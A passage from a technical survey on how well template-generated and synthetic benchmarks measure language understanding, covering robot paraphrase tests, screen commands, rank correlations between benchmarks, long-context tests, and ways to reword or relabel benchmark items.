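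*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) goes further and argues that the main fault lies in the design, because robots can still identify which task a paraphrase refers to. Yin and Zhang compared the movements a model planned after a paraphrase with those it planned after each of the ten original instructions. The closest match was the right task in 94% of cases for π<sub>0.5</sub>, 68% for VLA-Adapter and 52% for SmolVLA, compared with 10% for guessing. This is good evidence that much of the meaning survives, though SmolVLA's closest match was a wrong task in nearly half the cases.

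In a second experiment, Yin and Zhang replaced the internal signal produced by the paraphrase with the one produced by the original instruction, just before the last stage of VLA-Adapter. Success rose from 60% to 96%. This shows only that the last stage works when it receives a familiar signal. It doesn't prove their conclusion that the right information had survived, because the replacement supplied that information.

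Their redesign of VLA-Adapter supports the argument better. They passed the instruction through a separate text model that had learned from far more varied language, and retrained the part of VLA-Adapter that controls the arm. The retraining used only the ten original instructions, but the score on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 70.9%. When they added the text model but left the old route for the instruction in place, the score barely changed. Narrow training is therefore most harmful when a model has to learn both how to read and how to act from the same ten sentences.

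LIBERO-Para's average drop does not estimate what users would experience, because the benchmark's mix of wordings is arbitrary. In 52% of its paraphrases, the object has a new name. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds on 90.0% of the paraphrases that keep the name and 41.7% of the others, which averages to about 65% overall when weighted by their shares. If users renamed the object in only 10% of their commands, the same accuracies would give 0.90 × 90.0 + 0.10 × 41.7 = 85.2%. The drop from the original instructions would then be about 13 points instead of 33. Li and colleagues' paraphrases never rename objects, which probably explains why the same model's success rate fell by only 10.4 points on them.

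Nobody has published the share of commands to robots like these that use a different name for an object than the training data does. The share is probably high in homes, where people don't know which names the training data uses and some call the stove a cooker.

LIBERO-Para is also limited by having only ten underlying commands. As Arora and colleagues concede, a system could do well on it by sorting every sentence into one of ten categories. A household robot would also hear commands that fit none of them. Even the sorting isn't trivial, since Li and colleagues found that matching a sentence to the most similar training instruction failed for a quarter of the restructured sentences in the Spatial suite.

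Arora and colleagues took a small step in this direction by asking for two tasks in one sentence, such as opening a drawer and then putting the wine bottle on the rack. CoBoVLA completed both tasks in 78 of 160 attempts, without having seen a demonstration of two tasks in a row. SmolVLA failed to complete even the first task in all 80 of its attempts. Misreading accounted for only 18 of CoBoVLA's 82 failures. More often, the robot undid the first task while doing the second, for instance by closing the drawer it had just opened. Counting every failure as a language error would therefore have greatly overstated the number of language errors.

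Test instructions can also be reworded by accident. Arora and colleagues found that some copies of LIBERO have different wording for five of the ten Goal instructions, such as "open the middle layer of the drawer". On those five tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 37 of 50 attempts with the standard wording and 11 of 50 with the altered wording. CoBoVLA's successes fell from 46 to 28. A researcher who used an altered copy could easily mistake the effect of the wording for poor control of the robot's arm.

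### Commands for screens

A comparison as clean as LIBERO-Para's is harder to find for screen commands. The drop in scores already mentioned, from RicoSCA's generated commands to PixelHelp's instructions from help pages, is a clear reason for caution about the generated commands, but its size does not measure the effect of wording.

PixelHelp's instructions have two to eight steps, while RicoSCA's have one. Suppose a system gets 95% of single steps right, whatever the wording, and its errors are independent. It will complete 0.95<sup>2</sup> = 90% of two-step instructions but only 0.95<sup>8</sup> = 66% of eight-step ones. A tester who compared whole instructions with single commands would therefore see a large drop even if natural wording caused no difficulty. Scoring each step separately avoids this problem.

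PixelHelp is also small. With 187 instructions, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. The margin for RicoSCA's 295,476 commands would be about 0.2 points if they were independent, but RicoSCA measures something less useful. PixelHelp's wording is natural but not typical of users. People who write help pages know what each menu is called and want readers to find it, so they have good reason to copy its label, whereas someone who needs the help page may not know the label.

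UI-I2E-Bench, the 2025 benchmark from the earlier comparison of UGround and OmniParser, covers more of what such a person might say. Its implicit instructions resemble the renamed objects in LIBERO-Para, because a system can't rely on finding the instruction's words on the screen. The effect again varies a lot between systems, with implicit instructions lowering UGround's score far more than OmniParser's.

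Differences between types of instruction are weaker evidence of the effect of wording than differences between paraphrases, because the buttons that people describe by their function may be small icons without text, which are harder to find under any description. A tester could isolate this effect by writing both kinds of instruction for every target, such as "click the funnel icon" and "show me only the cheap ones", and comparing the results for each pair.

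The tester would also have to decide what counts as success. Many screens offer two ways to go back, such as an arrow in the app and a button on the phone. If the answer key contains only the arrow, a system that presses the button fails the item, although the user would be satisfied. Explicit instructions rarely cause this problem because they name the control, but implicit ones often allow several correct actions. A test that accepts only one click can therefore make natural wording look harder than it is. The tester could give credit for either action by checking the state of the app afterwards, as LIBERO checks the state of the drawer.

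## Checking whether the benchmark ranks systems correctly

Many people use benchmark scores only to compare systems. Scores that are far too high can still serve that purpose, as long as they are too high for all the systems. Suppose three assistants get 96%, 92% and 88% of template commands right, but only 80%, 71% and 65% of users' commands. The benchmark overstates their accuracy by 16 to 23 points but still ranks them correctly.

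Tests written by language models can be easier or harder than existing tests. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had language models write new versions of two reading tests, and models found the new versions easier than the human-written originals. *YourBench* (2025), a tool that generates questions from documents, produced harder questions than those in MMLU, but seven average scores were in exactly the same order on both tests. The agreement was much weaker for scores on single subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.30.

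### Concurrence and Kendall's tau

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, introduced the term *concurrence* for the degree to which two benchmarks rank the same modelling approaches alike. A modelling approach is a network design plus a training method. To measure concurrence, a tester trains and tests every approach on each benchmark separately, then calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores. Because every approach is trained on both benchmarks, concurrence helps a developer choose an approach, but it doesn't measure how a system trained on templates will perform with users.

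A common measure of agreement between rankings is *Kendall's tau*, which compares the systems two at a time. A pair is concordant if the same system wins on both benchmarks, and discordant if each benchmark has a different winner. Leaving ties aside,

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. A tau of 0.8 means that the benchmarks put 90% of pairs of systems in the same order.

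*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) reports how four parsers scored on SCAN's generated commands and GeoQuery's human-written questions. In both tests, the items were longer than those the parsers had trained on.

| Parser | SCAN | GeoQuery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntactic Attention | 15.2% | 23.6% |
| CGPS | 20.3% | 9.3% |
| T5-Base | 14.4% | 39.1% |
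| NQG | 100% | 37.4% |

Four parsers make six pairs. NQG beats Syntactic Attention and CGPS on both benchmarks, which gives two concordant pairs. The other four pairs are discordant. CGPS beats Syntactic Attention and T5-Base on SCAN but loses to both on GeoQuery. T5-Base loses to Syntactic Attention and NQG on SCAN but beats both on GeoQuery. Tau is therefore (2 − 4) ÷ 6 = −0.33.

Four systems are too few to draw conclusions from tau alone. Syntactic Attention leads T5-Base by only 0.8 points on SCAN, and if T5-Base had led instead, tau would have been 0. Two unrelated rankings of four systems have a tau of −0.33 or lower by chance three times in eight.

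### Question-answering benchmarks mostly agree

Liu and colleagues tested 20 approaches from 2016 to 2020 on 32 benchmarks. Where necessary, they converted the benchmarks to a single format, in which the system copies its answer from a passage. Their main reference benchmark was SQuAD, for which crowd workers wrote questions while looking at Wikipedia passages.

Among six human-written benchmarks, tau ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. The three values below 0.8 all involved DROP, which tests numerical reasoning. The table compares these benchmarks and several program-made ones with SQuAD. The figures in the last two rows are derived from the scores Liu and colleagues published for each approach.

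| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Tau with SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QAMR | Crowd workers | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers, combining facts from two passages | 0.92 |
| NewsQA | Crowd workers who saw only a summary | 0.87 |
| NaturalQuestions | Search-engine logs | 0.84 |
| DROP | Crowd workers, asking about quantities | 0.77 |
| Children's Book Test | A program that blanks out a name in a story | 0.88 |
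| LAMBADA | A program that blanks out the last word of a passage | 0.85 |
| ReCoRD | A program that blanks out a name in a news summary | 0.79 |
| WikidataSyntheticQA | A program that turns database facts into word strings | 0.86 |
| FuzzySyntheticQA | A program that draws random words | −0.27 |

The value for NaturalQuestions is encouraging for anyone who relies on crowdsourced utterances. SQuAD's workers could see the answer and tended to reuse the passage's words, while the NaturalQuestions questions came from people typing searches with no passage in front of them. The two benchmarks still agree on about 92% of pairs.

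These values slightly overstate the agreement because the 20 approaches fall into two groups. Ten start from a network, such as BERT, that was already trained on large amounts of text, and ten learn almost everything from the benchmark's own training data. On SQuAD, every pretrained approach beats every approach without pretraining, so this split alone determines the order of 100 of the 190 pairs. A benchmark that separated the groups correctly but ordered the approaches within each group at random would still have an average tau of 100 ÷ 190 = 0.53. A tau of 0.84 is well above that, and Liu and colleagues found that the human-written benchmarks also agree within each group.

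Filtering a benchmark's questions can change how it ranks systems. ReCoRD's builders removed every question that a strong model without pretraining could answer. This is probably why ReCoRD's ranking is similar to SQuAD's for approaches stronger than that model but not for weaker ones.

Liu and colleagues also tested smaller sets of human-written questions as an alternative to generated ones. When they cut SQuAD's training set from about 88,000 questions to 20,000 and kept the full test set, tau between the new and original system rankings was still 0.94. With 1,000 training questions, it was 0.77. A developer who wants only a ranking may therefore be able to afford human-written questions.

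### From bAbI to random words

bAbI did not rank the approaches as SQuAD does. Liu and colleagues used the 11 of its 20 tasks that suit the copying format, with 900 training questions each. The table shows six of the approaches on two of these tasks and on the two benchmarks that Liu and colleagues built afterwards. The first two approaches have no pretraining.

| Approach | SQuAD | bAbI task 1 | bAbI task 2 | FuzzySyntheticQA | WikidataSyntheticQA |
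| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RaSoR | 64.9% | 100% | 60% | 37.0% | 63.7% |
| FusionNet | 72.9% | 100% | 84% | 64.7% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 87.0% | 100% | 39% | 0.5% | 82.8% |
| BERT (large, whole-word) | 87.3% | 100% | 98% | 0.7% | 81.6% |
| SpanBERT (large) | 88.7% | 61% | 38% | 0.4% | 84.3% |
| ALBERT (xxlarge) | 89.1% | 100% | 100% | 53.8% | 86.3% |

On task 1, which asks where a character is, 18 of the 20 approaches got every question right. The two exceptions were versions of SpanBERT, one of the best approaches on SQuAD. RaSoR, which came last on SQuAD, beat RoBERTa by 21 points on task 2, which asks where an object is. Many bAbI scores are either near-perfect or near chance, so they barely reflect the differences that matter on SQuAD. More training data made this worse. With 9,000 training questions per task, almost every approach scored 100% on almost every task.

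Liu and colleagues then investigated what a generated benchmark needs to agree with SQuAD. They built FuzzySyntheticQA around a skill that helps on SQuAD, finding the part of the passage whose words resemble the question's. Each passage is 150 randomly drawn words, so neither the passages nor the questions made from them have any meaning. To make a question, a program picks one word in the passage as the answer, takes up to ten words from around it, and blanks out the answer. It then drops some of the question's words, moves others, and replaces some with related words.

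This benchmark ranks the ten approaches without pretraining much as SQuAD does, with a tau of 0.78, but tau is −0.24 for the ten pretrained approaches. Pretraining also gives no advantage on this benchmark, since FusionNet, which is not pretrained, beats every pretrained approach. This lowers tau across all twenty approaches to −0.27.

When Liu and colleagues took real passages from Wikipedia and generated the questions in the same way, the overall tau was still −0.19, so the lack of meaningful passages alone doesn't explain the low correlation. Failed training may be part of the explanation. Four of the pretrained approaches scored about 0.7% or less on the original version, which is what picking one of 150 words at random would give, so they seem to have learned nothing from the training questions. Liu and colleagues tried six training settings for each approach, and a better setting might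 have helped some of them learn.

WikidataSyntheticQA requires more knowledge of words. A program takes 50 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and writes each one as a string, such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". To make a question, it blanks out one part of a fact and may reword the other parts. The Jemison fact can become "Human XXXXX The River City", because Jemison is a human and Decatur's nickname is The River City. The answer is "birthplace". The program may also reverse a relation, so "employer" becomes "employee".

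The benchmark's text is clearly not natural language, but its tau with SQuAD is 0.86, higher than that of NaturalQuestions. The tau is 0.78 among approaches without pretraining and 0.82 among pretrained ones. The alternative names are essential. When Liu and colleagues removed them, a system only had to find the same string in the passage, and all the approaches scored close to 100%.

How well a benchmark ranks systems depends more on the skill it requires than on how natural its text looks. bAbI's sentences are grammatical English, but they require so little knowledge of words that pretraining hardly helps. WikidataSyntheticQA requires a system to recognise that different words refer to the same thing, which is also useful for answering people's questions, even though its strings are ungrammatical.

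This is strong evidence that unnatural text can rank approaches well, but weaker evidence that a tester can predict which unnatural text will. Liu and colleagues knew SQuAD's ranking when they designed WikidataSyntheticQA, and had already seen one design fail. Researchers had also originally evaluated the 20 approaches on SQuAD. A harder test would be to finalize the benchmark first, then see whether it correctly ranks approaches invented later.

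### Parsers built to solve SCAN

The ordinary networks that Lake and Baroni tried did badly on SCAN's harder parts. In response, other researchers designed networks specifically to combine familiar words in new ways, and several reached 100%. But these researchers had tested most of their designs only on generated sentences, so Shaw and colleagues asked whether the progress carried over to questions that people wrote.

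Syntactic Attention and CGPS are two of the specialised designs. T5-Base is a general language model trained on a large amount of text before it was trained on each dataset. NQG is Shaw and colleagues' own parser, which works out a grammar from the training examples. In the columns headed "new combinations", the test examples combine familiar parts in ways as different as possible from those in the training data.

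| Parser | SCAN, new combinations | GeoQuery, usual test | GeoQuery, new combinations | Spider, random split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syntactic Attention | 2.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% | |
| CGPS | 2.0% | 62.1% | 32.3% | |
| T5-Base | 15.4% | 92.9% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| NQG | 100% | 76.8% | 41.1% | 1.3% |
| NQG, with T5-Base as backup | 100% | 92.9% | 56.6% | 81.8% |

For the first four parsers, tau is 0.33 between the two new-combinations tests and −0.33 between the tests with longer items. With so few parsers, neither figure means much, and the individual reversals are more convincing. NQG leads T5-Base by 85 points on SCAN's new combinations but trails it by 13 on GeoQuery's. A developer who chose by SCAN score would have picked the parser that does worse on questions written by people.

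The way NQG works explains much of this reversal. It begins with a separate rule for every training example, then looks for general rules that can each replace several specific ones, to make the grammar smaller. For instance, it learns from SCAN that "thrice" means doing the preceding action three times. SCAN always expresses a given meaning with the same few words, so a small grammar covers the whole benchmark. People's questions are more varied, and NQG gives no answer when its rules don't fit the exact words of a question.

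On GeoQuery's usual test, NQG gives an answer to 80.2% of the questions, and 95.7% of its answers are right, which makes 0.802 × 95.7 = 76.8% overall. On the test with longer queries, it answers only 43.3%, and on Spider's random split, 1.5%. (Shaw and colleagues blame the Spider result largely on the complicated structure of SQL, so it isn't a clean measure of the effect of wording.)

Using T5-Base for whatever NQG can't answer gave the best results overall. The combination solved SCAN, matched T5-Base on GeoQuery's usual test, and raised the score on longer GeoQuery queries from 39.1% to 52.2%. So work on SCAN produced an idea that helps with human-written questions. But SCAN scores poorly predicted which finished parser would handle those questions best, because SCAN tests only one of the two skills they require.

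### Agreement among tests of new combinations

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, made a broader comparison of six approaches on 18 tests, most of them designed to check whether a system can handle new combinations. The tests came from two rule-generated datasets, SCAN and COGS (which pairs English sentences with formal meanings), and two datasets with questions written by people, GeoQuery and Spider.

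The same approach can score differently each time it is trained, so no two tests can be expected to agree perfectly. When Sun and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same test, the average tau was 0.76. They therefore counted 0.7 or more as high agreement, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of tests reached that threshold.

| Pair of tests | Number of pairs | Average tau | Pairs with a tau of 0.7 or more |
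| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both human-written | 28 | 0.54 | 7 |
| Both rule-generated | 45 | 0.22 | 1 |
| One of each | 80 | 0.19 | 2 |

These results are much stronger evidence against SCAN as a guide to other tests than against rule-generated tests in general, because eight of the ten rule-generated tests come from SCAN. All but one of the 45 rule-generated pairs include a SCAN test, as do 64 of the 80 mixed pairs. Of the four datasets, COGS, the other rule-generated one, had the highest average agreement with the rest, at 0.36. When Sun and colleagues compared tests with longer items, tau was 0.54 between COGS and GeoQuery but −0.09 between SCAN and GeoQuery.

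SCAN has a problem similar to bAbI's. On the test that withholds combinations with "jump" from training, T5 scored 95.0% and the other five approaches scored between 0.0% and 0.4%. The order of those five is mostly noise, but it accounts for 10 of the 15 pairs of approaches that tau compares. Sun and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain the low agreement and found almost no correlation between the average score on a pair of tests and the pair's tau. That check would miss this case, because T5's score raises the average to 16% even though the other five are near zero.

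In another experiment, they replaced some of the words in three of the datasets with invented ones, without changing the sentence structure. Only the pretrained approaches lost accuracy, so the ranking changed too. For GeoQuery's usual test, tau between the rankings on the original and altered versions was 0.54 or 0.69, depending on how they invented the words. Familiar words evidently give pretrained approaches an advantage that has little to do with combining parts, so a test that contains such words measures both that advantage and the ability to combine parts.

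### Finding facts in long documents

Rule-generated tests are also popular for measuring how well language models use long documents, because a program can make a document of any length. In the best-known, the needle-in-a-haystack test, the program hides a sentence containing a fact among unrelated essays and asks the model for that fact. Studies of these tests compare finished models without retraining them for each benchmark, so they examine whether the tests correctly rank systems rather than the approaches used to build them.

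They usually report *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is based on how far each system moves between the rankings:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Like tau, the coefficient runs from −1 to 1, but it is usually farther from zero, so the values in the rest of this section look better than tau values would for the same rankings.

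*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared 35 models' scores on synthetic tests with their scores on practical tasks, such as summarising legal documents and answering questions with citations, using inputs of about 130,000 tokens (pieces of words). None of the synthetic tests had an average correlation above 0.8 with the practical tasks. On the needle test, as on bAbI, most models scored either 100% or close to zero, which left few differences to rank. A harder version in the RULER test collection surrounds the needle with similar ones. Its scores varied more between models and better predicted performance on the practical tasks.

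Questions about a set of retrieved passages were even better at predicting how models ranked on practical tasks. All the passages are related to the question, so a model can't find the answer just by finding the passage on the right subject. But the rankings also differed from one practical task to another. Models that were good at finding facts were not always good at citing them, so no single test, generated or natural, could have predicted the rankings on every task.

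Later studies have confirmed that the design of a generated test matters a great deal. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fills templates to make biographies of imaginary people, with sentences like "The hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez is radio-controlled model collecting." The needle is one biography among many similar ones, so it doesn't stand out as it would in an unrelated essay. Across 12 models, scores on this benchmark correlated at 0.853 with HELMET's but only 0.559 with RULER's. The sentences are as stiff as any template's, but the model has to tell similar people apart, as real documents also require. Yang and colleagues also found that models retrieve numbers more easily than other facts, so a test whose needles are all numbers can overstate their ability.

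Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found an even closer match in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*. They hid labelled questions in unrelated documents and asked 11 open models to find, answer and combine them. They then compared the results with the models' average scores on three benchmarks of realistic tasks.

| Generated test | Rank correlation with realistic tasks |
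| --- | --- |
| Finding a labelled question and answering it | 0.95 |
| Ignoring similar or conflicting labels | 0.94 |
| Calculating with several answers | 0.94 |
| Combining answers from several documents | 0.91 |
| Using the relations between documents | 0.77 |
| GSM-Infinite, an existing generated benchmark | 0.70 |
| OOLONG-synth, an existing generated benchmark | 0.17 |

In this version of the simple retrieval test, a model also has to answer the question it finds, and scores ranged from 5% to 74%, wide enough to tell models apart. This may explain why the test's correlation of 0.95 seems to contradict Yen and colleagues' results. The high correlations are also partly due to the choice of models, many of which are smaller and larger members of the same families. Almost any reasonable test will rank a model with 32 billion parameters above one with 7 billion from the same family. But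 the choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because OOLONG-synth had a correlation of only 0.17 on the same models.

A test that separates one group of systems can also fail to separate another. *CoPE* (2026), which proposes a change to how models keep track of word positions, compared several such methods on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. All of them were almost perfect on RULER's harder needle test, which had separated Yen and colleagues' models, but they differed clearly on realistic tasks. Questions written by language models can also be too easy to separate systems well. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.923 with human-written benchmarks when Llama-4-Maverick wrote the questions. GPT-4.1 mini's questions were too easy, and models' accuracy on them had a correlation of only 0.276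 with their accuracy on human-written questions.

### Two tests of robots' language that disagree

Two benchmarks meant to measure the same weakness can rank systems differently. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* ran six robot models on both LIBERO-Para and the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus.

| Model | Reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-Para |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 91.1% | 82.2% |
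| Cosmos Policy | 89.1% | 70.5% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 89.0% | 75.7% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 83.9% | 74.3% |
| FastWAM | 67.0% | 51.2% |

The tests agree on the best and worst models but not on the order in between. Cosmos Policy falls from second place to fifth, GR00T-N1.7 rises from fifth to third, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 moves from third to second. The squared differences in rank add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 14 ÷ (6 × 35) = 0.60. Kendall's tau is 0.47, based on 11 concordant and 4 discordant pairs. Two unrelated rankings of six systems would have a tau at least this high about 14% of the time.

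Three of the four discordant pairs involve Cosmos Policy, and tau would be 0.80 without it. Its results are also among the least certain, because *IndustrialVLA-Bench* lists them as awaiting verification, and Cosmos Policy's lead over Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on LIBERO-Plus is only 0.05 points before rounding.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks rather than the rewordings, since only LIBERO-Plus includes suites in which a robot can often infer the task from the scene. Comparing the models on only the Goal suite tasks in LIBERO-Plus would test this explanation, but *IndustrialVLA-Bench* reports only overall figures.

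The models' scores on the original LIBERO instructions differ by only 1.6 points, yet their rank correlation with LIBERO-Para scores is 0.77, compared with 0.60 for scores on LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions. Six models are too few to distinguish these two correlations, so the result does not show that the original instructions are the better test of language.

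## Repairing a rule-generated benchmark and reporting its scores

A benchmark with unnatural sentences is often worth repairing, because its scenes, answer checks and logical forms may have taken far more work than its wording. The easiest repairs change only the sentences, while repairs that take more work also add the kinds of things users ask for.

### More templates and synonyms

Developers can write more templates and list synonyms for each slot. In the toy generator for screen commands, new templates could put the button first, add "please" or leave out the verb. Developers can add any sentence structure they can think of this way. More templates also narrow the margin of error, because items from the same template tend to succeed or fail together.

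Campagna and colleagues made this repair on a large scale for their virtual assistant. Their first training set came from one template per function, which crowd workers reworded. A parser trained on it got 95% of similar reworded commands right, but only 48% of those that combined functions in new ways and about 40% of realistic commands. Collecting more rewordings did not help, because they added little variety. The team then wrote 1,119 templates for single functions, about 8.5 per function, and 145 for combining and filtering them. Accuracy rose to 87% on new combinations and 68% on the same kind of realistic commands, partly because the team also redesigned the formal language and trained on the generated sentences.

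The parser scored 62% on a final test with realistic commands. Its score on the reworded commands was still 25 points too high, though the two tests also differ in what the commands ask for. The extra templates did not fix the limited vocabulary. The program wrote 1.7 million sentences with only 770 different words, and the crowd's 24,451 rewordings raised the count to 2,104. Users also have single words, such as "autoreply" and "retweet", for what a template builds from parts, and Campagna and colleagues concluded that a parser has to learn these from real data.

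Developers need to check synonyms by hand because some change the request, as when "play" replaces "add". They should also keep some of the new templates out of training.

A language model can also write templates, and other models can rate them. Yang and colleagues had three models rate the clarity of EVM-QuestBench's 373 model-written templates for cryptocurrency commands from 1 (most precise) to 5 (most ambiguous). By average rating, 336 were precise, 37 were moderate and none were vague. Yang and colleagues conclude that the wording is consistently unambiguous, which a test that checks exact balances requires.

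The ratings also show that the benchmark contains no vague requests, such as "put some of my BNB into something safer". Its software has a setting that selects only vague templates, but there are none. Adding them would also require scoring that accepts a range of amounts or gives credit for asking the user a question. A clarity rating also doesn't measure naturalness, since a perfectly clear sentence may be one that people never use.

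### Rewording by a language model

A language model can reword thousands of generated sentences for a few dollars, but it may change their meaning. Bentham and Srikumar had three models reword the questions in InfiniteScienceGym, their benchmark of imitation research data, and compared 50 rewordings from each model with the originals. Depending on the model, 94% to 100% of the rewordings were fluent, but 62% to 96% kept the meaning. The table shows the percentage that kept the meaning, followed by the accuracy of five models on 500 questions in each wording.

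| | Template | Reworded by GPT-OSS 20B | Reworded by Qwen3 4B | Reworded by Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewordings that kept the meaning | | 96% | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4's accuracy | 49.2% | 48.0% | 43.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy | 43.7% | 41.9% | 28.7% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy | 29.7% | 30.0% | 29.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3 4B's accuracy | 26.5% | 24.2% | 25.5% | 22.3% |
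| Gemma 3 27B's accuracy | 24.2% | 23.2% | 22.2% | 22.7% |

With GPT-OSS's rewordings, the two strongest models lose 1.2 and 1.8 points. Based on how often their answers to the two wordings agreed, the margin of error for these drops is 3 to 4 points, so natural wording may not have hurt them. The paper's own margins of 0.2 points are too small for a sample of 500 questions. With Gemma's rewordings, the same models lose 10.1 and 15.9 points. The ranking also depends on which model rewords the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 beats GPT-OSS 20B by 14 points on the template questions but trails it by one point on Qwen's rewordings.

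One published example shows how a change in a question's meaning can look like a model's failure. The template question covers measurements in which oscillations stop within 269.3 seconds. Qwen's version covers cases "when oscillations have not yet died out within 269.3 seconds", which is the opposite condition. A model that reads the new question correctly will select the wrong rows for the original question, so its answer will be marked wrong.

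Errors like this could explain the entire drop in scores on Gemma's rewordings. If a model failed every altered question and the new wording had no other effect, Claude Opus 4.6 would score 0.62 × 43.7 = 27.1%, and GPT-5.4 would score 30.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 actually scored slightly higher than this, and GPT-5.4 scored clearly higher, so the drops are not evidence that either model has trouble with natural wording.

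An audit of 50 rewordings can show that a rewording model is bad, but it is too small to show that one is good. If two of the 50 have the wrong meaning, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Even a small share can change the ranking of models with close scores. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) reports four wrong rewordings in the 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, a published mathematics benchmark. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to last among four models, because it had received credit for answers that matched errors in the answer key.

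Their method costs less than $10. It flags any reworded question that most models fail even though they pass the original, on the assumption that the error is more likely to be in the question than in the models. It can't detect a rewording that changes the question's meaning but not its right answer. It can also flag a correct rewording that is hard, such as an indirect request. Somebody should therefore read the flagged items, since deleting them all could remove the kinds of sentences that the benchmark lacked.

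Another language model can check the rewordings instead of a person. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, a model checked about 50 rewordings of each of four kinds and judged that none of the reworded parameter descriptions, the most demanding kind, had changed the intent. However, a clean result from a model is weaker evidence than one from a person. Kaliutau (2026) demonstrated this in *Same Change, Different Meaning* by planting a small change, such as "often" to "always", in each of 80 passages. Four models judged whether each passage still meant the same, once with the rest of the text untouched and once with the rest reworded.

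The surrounding rewording made the judges miss many more of the changes. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages without the rewording and 60 of 77 with it. It approved one passage while describing the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". When instructed to check negation, frequency, certainty and similar details, it wrongly approved only one of 78. The same instructions helped the other judges, though Gemma 4 31B still wrongly approved 19 of 80. A tester who uses a model as a judge should give it a list of such details to check. Kaliutau did not measure how many good rewordings the list would cause a judge to reject, so a person still needs to check a sample of both the approved and the rejected ones.

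### The language model's own patterns

A language model's rewordings can keep the meaning of a sentence and still be unlike what users say. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) found that language models repeat sequences of parts of speech more often than people do in comparable texts. Rewording a benchmark with a model may therefore replace its builder's patterns with the model's. *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025) found that a model's rewordings of database questions were longer than the originals, but the average variety of words within a question was the same. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), models playing customers were more polite and hesitant than real customers, who were often blunt or angry when a delivery went wrong.

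Asking a model to imitate users' style helps less than one might hope. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested the search function of the Danish National Encyclopedia with 1,000 queries from its logs and with queries that a model wrote from the articles. Another model shortened the model-written queries to keywords, but a query like "impressionism French painting 19th-century style" is still longer than real users' queries like "Human anatomy".

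In one slower search method, a language model drafts an imaginary answer and the system looks for articles that resemble it. This method found sources for 86.4% of real queries, compared with 72.2% for the best ordinary search, an advantage of 14.2 points. On the shortened queries, its advantage was 32.9 points, more than twice as large. Some of the difference probably comes from what the queries ask about, but a developer who relied on the shortened queries to decide whether to use the slower method would still have greatly overestimated its benefit.

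Hussain and Nielbo put the contrast more strongly, saying that over 90% of synthetic queries seemed to need a language model's help, compared with 27.8% of real ones. The two figures seem to use different criteria. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which ordinary search found nothing, and by that criterion the figure for the shortened queries would be about 40%.

### Rewording by people

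Crowd workers cost more, at six cents a sentence in Herzig and Berant's study, but they add words that neither the developers nor a model would have chosen. Campagna and colleagues asked each worker for two rewordings of every sentence, because people who wrote only one made the most obvious change and people who had to write three struggled. Other workers then checked that the meaning was preserved. Rewording doesn't change what the requests ask for, and workers are still primed by the original sentence to use similar wording.

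Crowd workers may now also paste the task into a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The figure counts researchers, not workers, and the other 56 may have missed such use. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on one crowdsourcing platform admitted using a language model for open-ended questions.

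A tester who pays people for varied wording may therefore get text that follows a model's patterns. Researchers try to prevent this with warnings, attention checks and pages that block copying and pasting, but none of these is reliable, and neither is software meant to detect machine-written text. Very fast answers are a useful warning sign, since they suggest little effort whether or not a model was involved. Testers could also have people speak their requests, as the crowd workers in the in-car study did, although a determined worker could read out a chatbot's answer.

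### Labelling what users say

All the repairs so far start from the program's requests. To fix the meaning mismatch as well, a tester has to start from users' utterances and find the right answer to each one. Experts can do this, but they are slow and expensive. Herzig and Berant devised a cheaper method called GRANNO, short for grammar-driven annotation, in which crowd workers recognise a meaning instead of writing a sentence. It works as follows:

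1. Collect utterances without labels from a log or from people trying out a prototype.
2. Have the grammar generate a large number of canonical utterances, each with its logical form.
3. For each user utterance, have software pick the five canonical utterances with the most similar words.
4. Show these to a worker, who selects the one that means the same as the user's utterance or answers that none does. The logical form of the selected sentence becomes the label.
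5. Train a model on the workers' selections to recognise when two sentences mean the same.
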